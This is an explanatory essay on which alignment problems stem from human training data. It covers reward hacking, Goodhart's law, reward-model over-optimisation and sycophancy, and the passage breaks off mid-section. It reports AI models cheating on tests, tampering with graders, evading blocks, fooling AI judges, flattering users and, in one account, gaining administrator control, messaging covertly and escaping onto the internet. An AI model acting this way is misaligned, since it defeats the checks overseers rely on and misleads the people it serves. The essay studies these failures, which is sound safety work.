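# Which parts of the alignment problem depend on learning from human data

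## What would it mean for an alignment problem to depend on human data?

The alignment problem is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its designers or users intend. It arises because developers rarely write down a system's behaviour line by line. They supply a goal, a score or a large set of examples, and some procedure turns that into behaviour that may not match what they intended. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) sets a wider standard, under which an AI system's goals should fit people's values or interests.

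Today's leading AI systems are language models, which learn from human data: text that people wrote, demonstrations they gave and judgments they made. Their known failures include making up facts, producing toxic text and telling users what they want to hear. These failures might come from the data, since people also make things up and flatter each other, and a system that copies people or is graded by them could have picked up the habit. In that case, developers can hope to fix the failures by changing what a model reads or who rates it. If a failure has another source, it will also appear in systems that learn without human data.

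### Two framings of the problem

The worry is older than language models. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener, quoted in an article from BBVA OpenMind, warned about machines that people cannot effectively interfere with and urged care over "the purpose put into the machine". His warning is about a machine carrying out a purpose that someone has stated wrongly, and training data plays no part in it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, a talk by the institute's head, takes a similar approach, using the examples of a machine tasked with filling a cauldron and a button that suspends it. Arguments of this kind concern an abstract goal-directed system, one that selects actions because of the outcomes it expects from them. They depend little on how the system acquired its goal. One of their best-known conclusions is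 instrumental convergence, the claim that very different final goals make the same intermediate aims useful, such as gaining resources and surviving.

Later work focused on machine learning. Taylor and colleagues (2016) set out eight areas of research on aligning advanced machine-learning systems, and asked for solutions that would still apply to systems far more capable than those of the day. Ngo and colleagues objected that most earlier writing relied on abstract concepts, many of them from classical AI, and asked whether any version of its arguments held for modern neural networks. They assumed that developers would train a large network on a broad mass of data, then adjust it with rewards based on human feedback. They argued that a capable enough system trained this way could learn to exploit its raters' mistakes, acquire unintended goals and seek power to achieve them.

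This made the argument easier to check against experiments, but also tied it to systems trained on large amounts of human data. Some parts of the argument clearly depend on people, because human raters reward what looks good to them and a model can gain by merely looking good. Other parts draw on systems that had no human examples, including digital organisms that evolved to behave differently while being tested. Even a reader who accepts the whole argument cannot tell which parts would still hold if systems were trained differently.

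### Where human information enters

Human data is the examples and judgments that a system learns from. It doesn't include the other things people supply, such as rules, simulators and the programs that assign scores. This distinction is more useful than asking whether a system depends on people, because every AI system contains something that a person made.

Stockfish, the chess program that won a leading computer championship in 2016, had a hand-written goal and a planner. According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), its programmers chose features of a position, such as the value of the pieces, the pawn structure and the safety of the king, and gave each a weight, partly by hand and partly by automatic tuning. The program scored each position by adding up its weighted features, and searched through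 moves and replies, about 70 million positions a second, for the line with the best score. Its features, weights, search rules and tuned book of openings contained a great deal of expert human knowledge, but the program did not learn by imitating anyone's play.

Reinforcement learning (RL) replaces much of this manual work with trial and error. It makes actions more likely when a high reward follows them, and in the simplest case a programmer writes the reward. For example, a network that learns an Atari video game receives the pixels on the screen as input and the game's score as its reward. People wrote the game and its scoring rule, but nobody shows the network how to play.

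In self-play, a system improves by playing against copies of itself. The standard example is AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that Silver and colleagues built for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. It starts with random weights. For each position its neural network produces a set of move probabilities **p** and a prediction *v* of the final result. A search through 800 simulated continuations yields a better set of probabilities, **π**, from which the program picks its move. When the game ends, the rules give the true result *z*: −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw, +1 for a win. Training then adjusts the network's weights θ to make this quantity smaller:

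l = (z − v)² − **π**ᵀ log **p** + c‖θ‖²

The squared difference penalises wrong predictions of the result, the logarithm pulls the network's move probabilities towards those of the search, and the term with the constant c keeps the weights from growing too large. After training for nine hours on 44 million games of chess, AlphaZero played 100 games against Stockfish and lost none.

A system can behave in ways that look human without learning from human data. Silver and colleagues list all the knowledge of the games that people gave AlphaZero. It had the rules, which it used to simulate moves and score finished games. Its inputs and outputs matched the grid of the board and the ways the pieces move. The designers also used the typical number of legal moves to set how much it experimented, and they cut off very long games. The list includes no human games. Yet AlphaZero discovered the twelve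 most popular human openings, and Ngo and colleagues cite later work which found that its network had learned human chess concepts, including king safety, which Stockfish's programmers had put in by hand.

Simulated evolution doesn't need human examples either. A computer copies a population of digital genomes with random changes, keeps those that do best and repeats. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) compares the usual version to horse breeding, because a researcher chooses what to breed for by writing a fitness function that scores each candidate. For a walking robot, the score might be the distance it covers before falling. Other experiments have no fitness function, and the organisms compete for processor time or storage, so people supply only the simulated world.

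Imitation of text is at the opposite extreme. In pretraining, the first stage of training a language model, the model learns to predict the next piece of text, and nearly every piece contains human information. Even synthetic text is indirectly human data if the models that generated it learned from people. Anthropic lists synthetic data from other models among the training data for its model Claude Sonnet 5.5, along with public information from the internet and public and private datasets. In *Supplement to “Why AI alignment could be hard”*, the researcher Ajeya Cotra sums up the signal in imitation as "What would a human do?" Cotra argues that a model with only this signal would approximate people, though it could still get more done than any person by running faster or in many copies.

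Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) tries to turn a model that predicts web pages into one that helps people. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) describes the method. People compare samples of behaviour, a second model learns to predict which they prefer, and the system trains to maximise the predicted preference. This second model saves labour, because an RL system needs hundreds or thousands of hours of experience and people cannot score all of it.

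In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used this method to turn OpenAI's language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT. The process relied on four kinds of human data. GPT-3 had already learned from internet text, and the prompts came mostly from OpenAI's customers. About 40 contractors wrote demonstrations of good answers to some 13,000 prompts and ranked the model's outputs on 33,000. The final round of RL used another 31,000 prompts with no new human labels, but its reward came from a model trained on the contractors' rankings. Ouyang and colleagues say that this aligns the system to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and researchers, and not to human values at large.

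RL with verifiable rewards replaces the human rater with a program, such as a test suite or a proof checker. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained with rewards for correct final answers and correct formatting. DeepSeek showed it no worked examples of reasoning. Its score on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

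Unlike AlphaZero, R1-Zero started from a model that had already been trained on a vast amount of human text. Its maths questions came from exams and competitions, with reference answers, and DeepSeek's coding tasks included 8,000 bug fixes based on real issues from the code-sharing site GitHub. Producing such tasks is now an industry. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in it for the research group Epoch AI in early 2026, report typical prices of $200 to $2,000 per task and describe companies struggling to manage and check the contractors who write them. The human contribution has shifted from rating answers to writing questions and graders. A question with a reference answer is still human data, but it specifies only the answer the model should reach, not how to reach it.

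### The counterfactual test

We can sort alignment difficulties by asking whether each would remain if the system had no human data but was otherwise as similar as possible. A difficulty that would vanish is data-dependent. If it would remain, we can imagine removing the training as well, so that a planner pursues a hand-written goal, as Stockfish did. A difficulty that vanishes only at this second step is training-dependent, because it comes from training a neural network on any data at all. One that still remains is goal-dependent, because it comes from pursuing an imperfectly specified goal by whatever method.

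Suppose a chess program learns entirely by playing other programs. Its scorer counts a forfeit as a win, so it learns to make moves that crash its opponents. Suppose also that a chat assistant learns from human ratings and comes to agree with whatever the user already believes. Both are examples of reward hacking, in which a system gets high scores without doing the job. Lehman and colleagues describe something similar to the chess case in a 1997 student tournament of five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board, where an evolved player won many games by requesting a square so far away that its opponents ran out of memory.

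The chess program's trick is goal-dependent. It cannot be data-dependent, because the program has no human data to remove. The trick does not require a neural network either. A planner searching for any route to a "win" would also choose the crashing move if its model of the game covered crashes.

The assistant that flatters its users is harder to classify. If a proof checker replaced its human raters, agreeing with the user would earn no reward, so the flattery seems to depend on human data. But flattery is also an example of a broader failure, scoring well without doing the work, which can occur without human raters. For example, a model can write broken code that passes a weak test suite. The classification therefore depends on how broadly we describe the failure. Human data can shape the form a failure takes even when the incentive behind it has another source.

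### Limits of the test

Removing human data from a system's training also changes what the system can do, which makes comparisons hard to interpret. A chat assistant trained without human text could not chat. AlphaZero has never lied to a user, but only because it has no language. Its skill does not even transfer between board games. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on RL and games, points out that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well. If a failure is absent from a system without human data, that is therefore only weak evidence that the failure depends on human data, unless the system was capable of it. Finding the failure in such a system is much more informative, because one clear case is enough to show that it can occur without human data.

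Real systems also never differ in their data alone. GPT-3 and InstructGPT come close. Ouyang and colleagues write that the two share an architecture and "differ only" in the fine-tuning on human data, but that fine-tuning added further optimisation as well as data. Both models were also pretrained on the same internet text, so comparing them shows the effect of adding more human data to a model already trained on a very large amount of it.

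The second round of human data had mostly good effects. Contractors preferred the large InstructGPT's answers to those of the equally large GPT-3 about 85% of the time. On tasks where an answer should contain only information the user supplied, the rate of made-up information fell from 41% to 21%. The *DeepSeek-R1* experiments also suggest that human data can help. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. For the next model, DeepSeek added thousands of conversational examples, which human annotators had helped to rewrite and check, and a reward for keeping to one language. The model could mix the languages only because it had been trained on human text in both, and the examples in a human style then helped to stop the mixing.

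A programmed score has the opposite problem, because it leaves out whatever its author thought too obvious to write down. Lehman and colleagues describe an evolutionary search for an optical design that produced a lens more than 20 metres thick, which met every formal requirement. An engineer rating the candidates by eye would have rejected it. Ngo and colleagues likewise acknowledge that rewards based on human feedback help to avoid the most obvious errors, though systems can still exploit those rewards. The test therefore has to cover both the difficulties that would disappear if the human data were removed and the new ones that would appear.

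## Does reward hacking come from human feedback?

Reward hacking requires a score that differs from what the designer wants and a process that searches for high scores. Either human raters or a few lines of code can supply such a score. In 2016 OpenAI trained a system to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game, with the game's points as the reward. As Skalse, Howe and colleagues recount in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), the boat went round in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the track. The designers wanted the boat to race, and the points were a proxy, or measurable stand-in, for that. Nobody had shown the system how to play or rated its driving, so human data cannot explain the failure.

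### Exploits without human examples

Lehman and colleagues collected many more cases from researchers who ran experiments in simulated evolution. Karl Sims bred virtual creatures for speed across the ground, and some evolved tall, rigid bodies that simply fell over. An evolutionary program had to repair a faulty sorting routine. Its score penalised items that were out of order, and it found a repair that always returned an empty list. Other programs earned points for matching target outputs stored in text files. One of them deleted the files, and the scoring function then gave every program a perfect score.

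The software-repair search started from code that a person had written, but it had no examples of cheating to copy. Evolutionary search has found shortcuts in hardware too. Skalse and colleagues mention an evolved circuit that picked up radio signals from nearby computers instead of generating its own.

Lehman and colleagues conclude that such surprises are common in digital evolution, but their evidence is a set of anecdotes that researchers chose to send in, so it can't show how often they occur. Skalse and colleagues cite an experiment by Pan and others that comes closer to measuring a rate. Pan's group wrote flawed reward functions by hand for nine settings, and optimising them led to reward hacking in five. In some runs, the proxy and the true reward rose together for a while before the true reward suddenly collapsed and the proxy kept rising, so a designer who stopped watching before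 the collapse would have concluded that the proxy worked.

### Four ways a measure can fail

These cases are examples of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that go by this name.

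Regressional Goodhart is the simplest. The proxy equals the true value plus random noise, so choosing the highest score also selects for lucky noise. Suppose the true values of the options follow a normal distribution around zero, and the noise is independent, also normal and centred on zero, with the same variance. The expected true value G of an option with score m is then

E[G | score = m] = m × var(G) / (var(G) + var(noise)) = m / 2

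An option that scores 4 is worth 2 on average, and one that scores 2 is worth 1. The designer gets half the value the score indicates, but the highest-scoring option is still the best choice. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that this effect occurs with any inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems in the theory of agents, nevertheless treats it as the easiest of the four to handle, because a designer who knows how noisy the score is can correct for it with Bayes' rule.

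The problem gets worse if errors are usually small but occasionally enormous (a heavy-tailed distribution). Suppose a scoring program is exact except for a bug that adds a random amount of up to 1,000 points to one option in 10,000. True values again follow a normal distribution around zero, now with a standard deviation of 1. A search through 100 options will probably include none affected by the bug, and its top scorer will be worth about 2.5. A search through 100,000 options will include about ten affected options, and one of them will almost certainly score highest. That option's true value is about zero on average, no better than a random pick, so the longer search does worse.

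El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the tail of the error distribution determines whether Goodhart's law is weak or strong. They call the law weak when over-optimising the measure is useless for the true goal, and strong when it is harmful. The program that deleted its target files looks like an error from a heavy tail. Very few possible programs do that, but a long enough search found one that did and received a perfect score.

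In extremal Goodhart, the proxy tracks the goal over the ordinary range but not at the extremes. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds the speeds it was built for. Anyone who uses its readings to predict storm damage will be wrong about the storms that matter most. This is harder to anticipate than noise because data from ordinary conditions contains no sign of it.

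Causal Goodhart occurs when an action changes the measure without advancing the goal. Exam grades normally reflect learning, but a teacher who changes the grades doesn't make anyone learn more. Similarly, a coding agent that rewrites the tests it has to pass doesn't make its code any better.

Adversarial Goodhart is the only one of the four types that requires another agent with aims of its own, which could be a person or the AI system itself. The standard example, which may not be true, is that British officials in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras and people began breeding cobras to collect it. None of the four types requires the measure to be a human opinion.

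### Two theorems about imperfect goals

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) uses a mathematical model to study when an incomplete goal must lead to a bad result. In the model, a person cares about L attributes of the world and prefers more of each, but a robot's goal covers only some of them. Resources are limited, so beyond some point the robot can raise one attribute only by lowering another.

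Their example is a recommender system whose designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Total value is the sum of the four. To reflect users' finite attention, the model limits the sum of the four numbers' squares to 100. Total value is highest, at 20, when each attribute is 5. A system that maximises only the sum of revenue and engagement ends with about 7.1 for each of those and zero for diversity and well-being, a total of about 14.1.

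The general theorem removes the floor at zero. It assumes that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Formally, for every level of utility u, the set of feasible states with utility of at least u is compact. Diminishing returns on every attribute ensure this, given some technical conditions. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell then prove that if an attribute can fall far enough, optimising any fixed goal that omits it will eventually bring utility down to u or lower, however low u is. This happens because, as long as some of the omitted attribute is left, the robot can reduce it to get a little more of what its goal includes.

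The proof doesn't involve learning, raters or data. It assumes that the goal never changes and that the robot pursues it all the way to the maximum. Training runs stop well before that, and in the recommender example total value rises before it falls, so the theorem doesn't settle whether a real system gets far enough to do harm. The loss disappears if the robot can hold the omitted attributes constant. A person can also prevent it by continually updating the goal to cover whatever currently matters most, as long as the robot moves slowly and wastes nothing, so new information from people is a remedy in this model.

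Skalse and colleagues ask instead when a proxy is completely safe to optimise. They call a proxy hackable if there are two policies, or ways of behaving, that the proxy and the true reward rank in opposite orders. In their example, a robot can clean three rooms, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is safe, because no change that raises the proxy lowers the true total. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen, although the owner would rather have the two rooms.

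Safe proxies are rare. A policy's expected reward is the sum, over all states and actions, of how often the policy takes that action in that state times the reward for doing so. Because the sum is linear in these frequencies, each reward function has a single direction of steepest improvement in the space of possible behaviour. Skalse and colleagues prove that if two reward functions have different directions, some small change in behaviour raises expected reward under one and lowers it under the other, provided the available policies leave room for small changes in every direction. The set of all policies, including those that choose actions at random, meets this condition. In that setting, a proxy that distinguishes between policies at all is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does.

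The result changes when the system has only a finite list of policies to choose from, for example because it never chooses actions at random. If at least two policies on the list behave differently, every true reward has at least one safe proxy that is neither constant nor a perfect copy of it.

This theorem shows what could happen in environments with finitely many states and rewards that depend only on the current state and action. It doesn't establish how likely training is to find the bad policy, or how bad that policy would be. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that "*hackability* is far from a guarantee of hacking". The definition of hackability also includes harmless cases. For example, a dishwashing robot's proxy is technically hackable if some policy would solve climate change and leave the dishes dirty, but no robot will find that policy while learning to wash dishes.

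A later definition, from Laidlaw and colleagues, is closer to what developers worry about. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes it as starting from a reference policy under which the proxy and the true reward correlate. The proxy is hackable only if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy.

The boat, the evolved programs and the theorems together show that the core of reward hacking depends on pursuing a goal rather than on human feedback, because it can arise wherever something optimises an imperfect measure.

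### Over-optimising a learned reward

In RLHF, the reward comes from a model trained on people's judgments, so when optimisation against it goes wrong, the cause might be the judgments themselves or the model's imperfect copy of people's preferences. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, ran an experiment that helps to separate the two. They replaced the human raters with a fixed "gold" reward model and treated its scores as the truth. They then trained smaller proxy reward models on the gold model's labels, optimised a language model against each proxy, and tracked how the gold score changed.

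They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. The other method was RL. To compare them, Gao and colleagues measured how far the outputs had moved from those of the original model, using d, the square root of a standard statistical distance called the KL divergence. The gain in gold score, R, followed these curves:

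Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

RL: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β are fitted to the data and differ between the two methods. Roughly, α describes how fast the gold score improves at first, and β describes how strongly over-optimisation drags it down. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, the gold score under best-of-n would peak at 1.25 when d reached 2.5 and return to its starting value at d = 5. Under RL, the drag grows with the logarithm of d.

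Every proxy learned from the gold model's consistent judgments, which were free of the fatigue and shifting standards that affect human raters, but the decline still appeared. Errors in fitting a network to a limited number of examples are therefore enough to cause over-optimisation, which makes this part of the problem training-dependent. Human raters add further weaknesses, including a taste for flattery.

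Because the "true" judge was itself a model, the curves do not show how fast real people's satisfaction would fall. The experiment also removed only the human raters and kept most of the human data, since the language models had been trained on human text. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons but found no clear law for its effect. It also notes that later work found the same rise and fall in methods without a separate reward model.

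Gao and colleagues also cautioned that their curves might break down for models capable of deliberately manipulating the proxy. The models they tested were too weak to do this.

A quirk in a learned reward has affected commercial models. In 2026 several versions of ChatGPT began to bring up goblins and gremlins at every opportunity. According to *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, OpenAI traced this to a reward model meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality. The reward model gave higher scores to answers that mentioned such creatures, and OpenAI then used some of those answers to train further models.

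### Coding agents graded by programs

Skalse and colleagues wrote in 2022 that reward hacking had usually been avoidable in practice up to then. Developers have since trained models heavily with verifiable rewards, where a program grades the output. But a test suite, like human feedback, is a proxy, because it checks only a sample of what working code should do.

*Countdown-Code* (2026) uses an arithmetic puzzle to isolate the gap between the proxy reward, passing a check, and the true reward, correct arithmetic. A model can pass the check by solving the puzzle or by tampering with the code that checks the answer, and researchers can see exactly when the two rewards diverge.

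Some evidence suggests that this kind of training shifts a model's priorities towards the grader. Rogero describes an experiment in which OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deceptive behaviour, gave OpenAI's model o3 conflicting information about what users wanted and what the grading program would reward. As its training progressed, o3 increasingly favoured the grader.

Cheating by AI models in tests became common in 2025. Rogero reports one experiment in which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found reward hacking in 80% of attempts. The rate was still 80% when the prompt included "Please do not cheat", and it was 95% when the prompt asked the model to use only the methods the task's designer intended.

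Reported rates of reward hacking stayed high for much of 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, as quoted by Rogero, found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 tried to reward hack in about 80% of attempts on an early version of MirrorCode, a set of programming tasks. In June, the software company Cursor had an AI auditor read 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at another coding benchmark. The auditor judged that in 63% of the successful attempts, the model had looked up a known solution instead of working one out.

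At about the same time, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. METR normally estimates the length of task a model can handle, measured by how long the task would take a human. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the cheating.

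*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) checked 22 models on a benchmark of hacking tasks, where a model passes by submitting a secret string of text. Models passed 41.5% of the time but solved only 26.1% of the tasks honestly. In the other passes, they searched the internet for published solutions or read the answer from the test system's files. Earlier audits of the same benchmark found cheating in 0.3% of all attempts and 3.4% of successful ones, so the measured rate depends heavily on how auditors look for cheating.

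Some of the newest models have far lower rates. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from the security company Gray Swan, updated in December 2026, reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The share was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 18.6% for Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) adds that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash reached 62.8%. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using.

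Since every model faced the same scenarios, this spread suggests that developers' choices matter a great deal. It is less clear whether more capable models cheat more. Rogero cites two comparisons in which more capable models generally cheated more, each with one company's models as the exception, and a third in which they cheated less.

These agents had all read huge amounts of human text, no doubt including plenty about cheating on tests, so their behaviour alone couldn't show that reward hacking is independent of human data. That conclusion rests on the boat, the evolved programs and the mathematics. The coding agents show that replacing human raters with programs does not eliminate reward hacking, even in the most advanced systems.

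### Would better reward programs solve it?

Each of these exploits looks like a bug, and most have an obvious fix. The boat's designers could have rewarded progress around the track, and the sorting test could have checked that no items were missing. These examples alone don't show that reward hacking is just sloppy engineering that will fade as developers write better graders.

For some tasks, the reward can match the goal exactly, leaving no gap to exploit. AlphaZero's reward was the result of the game under the rules, which is exactly what its designers wanted it to improve. A proof checker comes close. It can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but someone still has to check that the statement expresses the question they meant to ask. Hardening the training environment also helps in messier areas such as coding. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the team behind Alibaba's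 Qwen models, examined coding agents after the team had closed known leaks in the environment. Attempts that involved tampering with tests or fitting the code to the visible ones then passed less often than the average attempt.

But the same team found that agents could still take shortcuts and pass, so it added a second model to monitor them during training. Most tasks that people care about have no exact specification, and agents keep searching for shortcuts after one is blocked. According to Rogero, when the Qwen team blocked certain actions on GitHub, its agents tried other commands to get around the block.

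A more serious case occurred at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. Models in training had exploited an internal software system for over two months, first to pass messages to one another and later to gain administrator control. OpenAI revoked the access, patched the holes and continued training. Days later the models found a new way to communicate through the same system. Soon afterwards they broke out onto the internet and attacked the AI repository Hugging Face, apparently to cheat on their tests.

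Penalising a model whenever a monitor spots it cheating makes the monitor part of the proxy, so Goodhart's law applies to the monitor too. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, point to models that learned to cheat too subtly for an AI judge to notice, or to trick the judge by impersonating it. They instead let the model learn from detected cheating, but only in a separate set of parameters, which they delete after training. In small models this also prevented cheating that the monitor had missed.

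So better graders reduce reward hacking without removing its source. Other changes have also helped. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. It credits changes ranging from RL grading to the make-up of the pretraining data, which suggests that human text can be part of the remedy.

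Developers can also explain what they mean to a language model, which nobody could do with the boat. In Kouremetis's study, the strictest instructions cut cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. However, four models cheated more under those instructions, and some of the remaining cheating shifted from web searches to probing the test system.

Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, had GPT-6 Astra play chess in a test of "your ability", on a computer that also held the chess engine Stockfish. The model used Stockfish in all 20 games without saying so. After Hoang added a short definition of "your own ability" as the model's own knowledge and reasoning, the model used Stockfish in none of five games. Five games is a tiny sample, but the result suggests that part of the original problem was an ambiguous instruction, which a few sentences can clarify for a system that understands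 human language.

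## What goes wrong because people judge the outputs?

Clear instructions help only if something correctly judges whether the model followed them. For most chat answers, that judge is a person or a reward model trained on people's choices. A human verdict is a proxy, so Goodhart's law would apply even if raters were merely imprecise, but people also err in predictable directions. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that people approve flawed answers when they are assertive, flattering or long. A model can learn to supply those qualities instead of a correct answer.

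### How comparisons become a reward

Raters usually choose between two answers to the same prompt, since scoring each answer on a scale takes more effort. The reward model turns those choices into a number r for every answer. The usual method is the Bradley-Terry formula, which gives the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If two outputs have equal rewards, the reward model predicts that a rater is equally likely to prefer either one. A wider gap between the rewards moves the predicted probability of preferring a given output closer to 0 or 1. Training adjusts the reward model until its probabilities fit the raters' choices as closely as possible.

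Suppose a user writes that people use only 10% of their brains. Answer A agrees and answer B corrects the mistake. If 60 of 100 raters choose A, the gap in reward that fits best is ln(60/40), or about 0.41, in favour of agreeing.

The language model then trains to earn high rewards, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) starts from the ideal result of this step, which multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(βr) and rescales the results to add up to one. Here r is the answer's reward and β measures how hard the training pushes. In the example, the odds of agreeing grow by a factor of 1.5^β, so a model that used to agree 30% of the time would agree 39% of the time at β = 1, 76% at β = 5 and 96% at β = 10. When training pushes hard, a modest majority among raters can therefore make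 the model agree almost every time. If the original model never agreed with false claims, this step would not make it start, because multiplying a probability of zero leaves it at zero.

Random mistakes by raters do less harm than a preference they share. Suppose 80% of careful raters would choose the correction, but inattention flips a fifth of all labels at random. Then 68% of the recorded choices still favour the correction, and the reward gap shrinks from 1.39 to 0.75 but keeps the same sign.

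Real mistakes are unlikely to be spread so evenly, because people are least sure about close comparisons. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, flipped 30% of the labels in a public set of comparisons. Flipping the clearest pairs left the reward signal largely intact, but flipping the closest ones nearly destroyed it. The standard quality check is accuracy, or how often the reward model predicts the raters' choices, and it is poor at detecting wrong labels. When Wu flipped 10% of labels at random, accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points.

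Wu also tested how firmly people hold such preferences. Fifty participants chose between pairs of AI answers and then had to justify their choices. On some trials the page secretly showed the answer they had rejected in place of the one they had chosen, and participants missed the swap 91% of the time. This suggests that many of the recorded preferences are shallow, though the 91% isn't an error rate for real rating work, where nobody swaps the answers.

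Raters also disagree with one another. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) reports agreement rates of 63% to 77% in three well-known projects. A single reward model treats the disagreement as noise, so the majority's preferences prevail. Comparisons also don't show how strongly a rater prefers an answer. In the paper's example, one kind of action is always worth 1 to the rater. Another is worth 10, but the rater notices its value only 40% of the time and otherwise counts it as 0. The first kind wins 60% of comparisons, although the rater values the second at 4 on average. Time pressure makes such oversights more common, and raters who earn a fixed fee per example have a reason to hurry.

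### Telling people what they want to hear

Sycophancy is the best-known failure that researchers trace to human approval. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found it in all five assistants they tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants praised an argument more when the user claimed to like it. They often dropped correct answers when a user replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

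To look for a cause, Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's rating data using 23 features, then used those features to predict which answer the raters had preferred. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred, and no single feature changed that probability by more than about 6%.

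They then tested the reward model behind Claude 2 on 266 popular misconceptions. It preferred a persuasive answer that endorsed the misconception over a bare correction 95% of the time. This was a demanding test, since each persuasive answer was the best of 4,096 attempts and the corrections gave no explanation. When the corrections did explain the error, the reward model usually preferred them, but on the hardest misconceptions it preferred the false answer 45% of the time.

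Shapira and colleagues have since linked such preferences to the effects of training. They collected many prompts containing a user's false belief and, for each one, used public reward models to score 64 answers that agreed with the belief and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing answers earned a higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers made a language model more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the others, and both effects grew with the number of answers. The net effect of human feedback on sycophancy therefore depends on what raters reward.

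In April 2025 OpenAI got that balance wrong in a product that 500 million people used each week, according to its *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. An update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after release. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), was that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

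When a model flatters a user, that same user decides whether to give the answer a thumbs-up. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that feedback from users produces more sycophancy than feedback from independent raters, because users who hold a false belief also favour answers that share it. They haven't tested this, and the GPT-4o case can't settle it because OpenAI changed several things at once.

Other human data is involved besides ratings. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models, from freshly pretrained to fully trained, on multiple-choice questions. They found two behaviours with different origins. One appeared even in models that had only read text. When a prompt contained someone's claim about the answer, these models shifted towards it, and they shifted more for a professor than for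 a stranger who is usually wrong. This is partly sensible, since models learn from human text that experts tend to be right.

The pretrained models, however, mostly kept their correct answers after the objection "Are you sure? I don't think that's right". Every model with further training gave in more often than its pretrained version at the same level of certainty. This tendency was already present after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, before any training on comparisons. Training on comparisons then reduced it in the Tülu 3 family, but it kept growing in the OLMo 2 family. So ratings can strengthen sycophancy, but removing them would not remove all of it.

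Most of these models were small, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and rates vary widely with the test. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a plain "Are you sure?" changed answers in only 4–11% of cases. Definitions also vary. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) identified five ways of measuring sycophancy and noted that research had not examined how people perceive the answers.

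### Wrong answers that look right

A suspicious reader can spot flattery. Wen and colleagues studied a worse possibility, that ordinary RLHF teaches a model to make its mistakes harder to find. They used two tasks with known correct answers. In one, the model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a coding problem.

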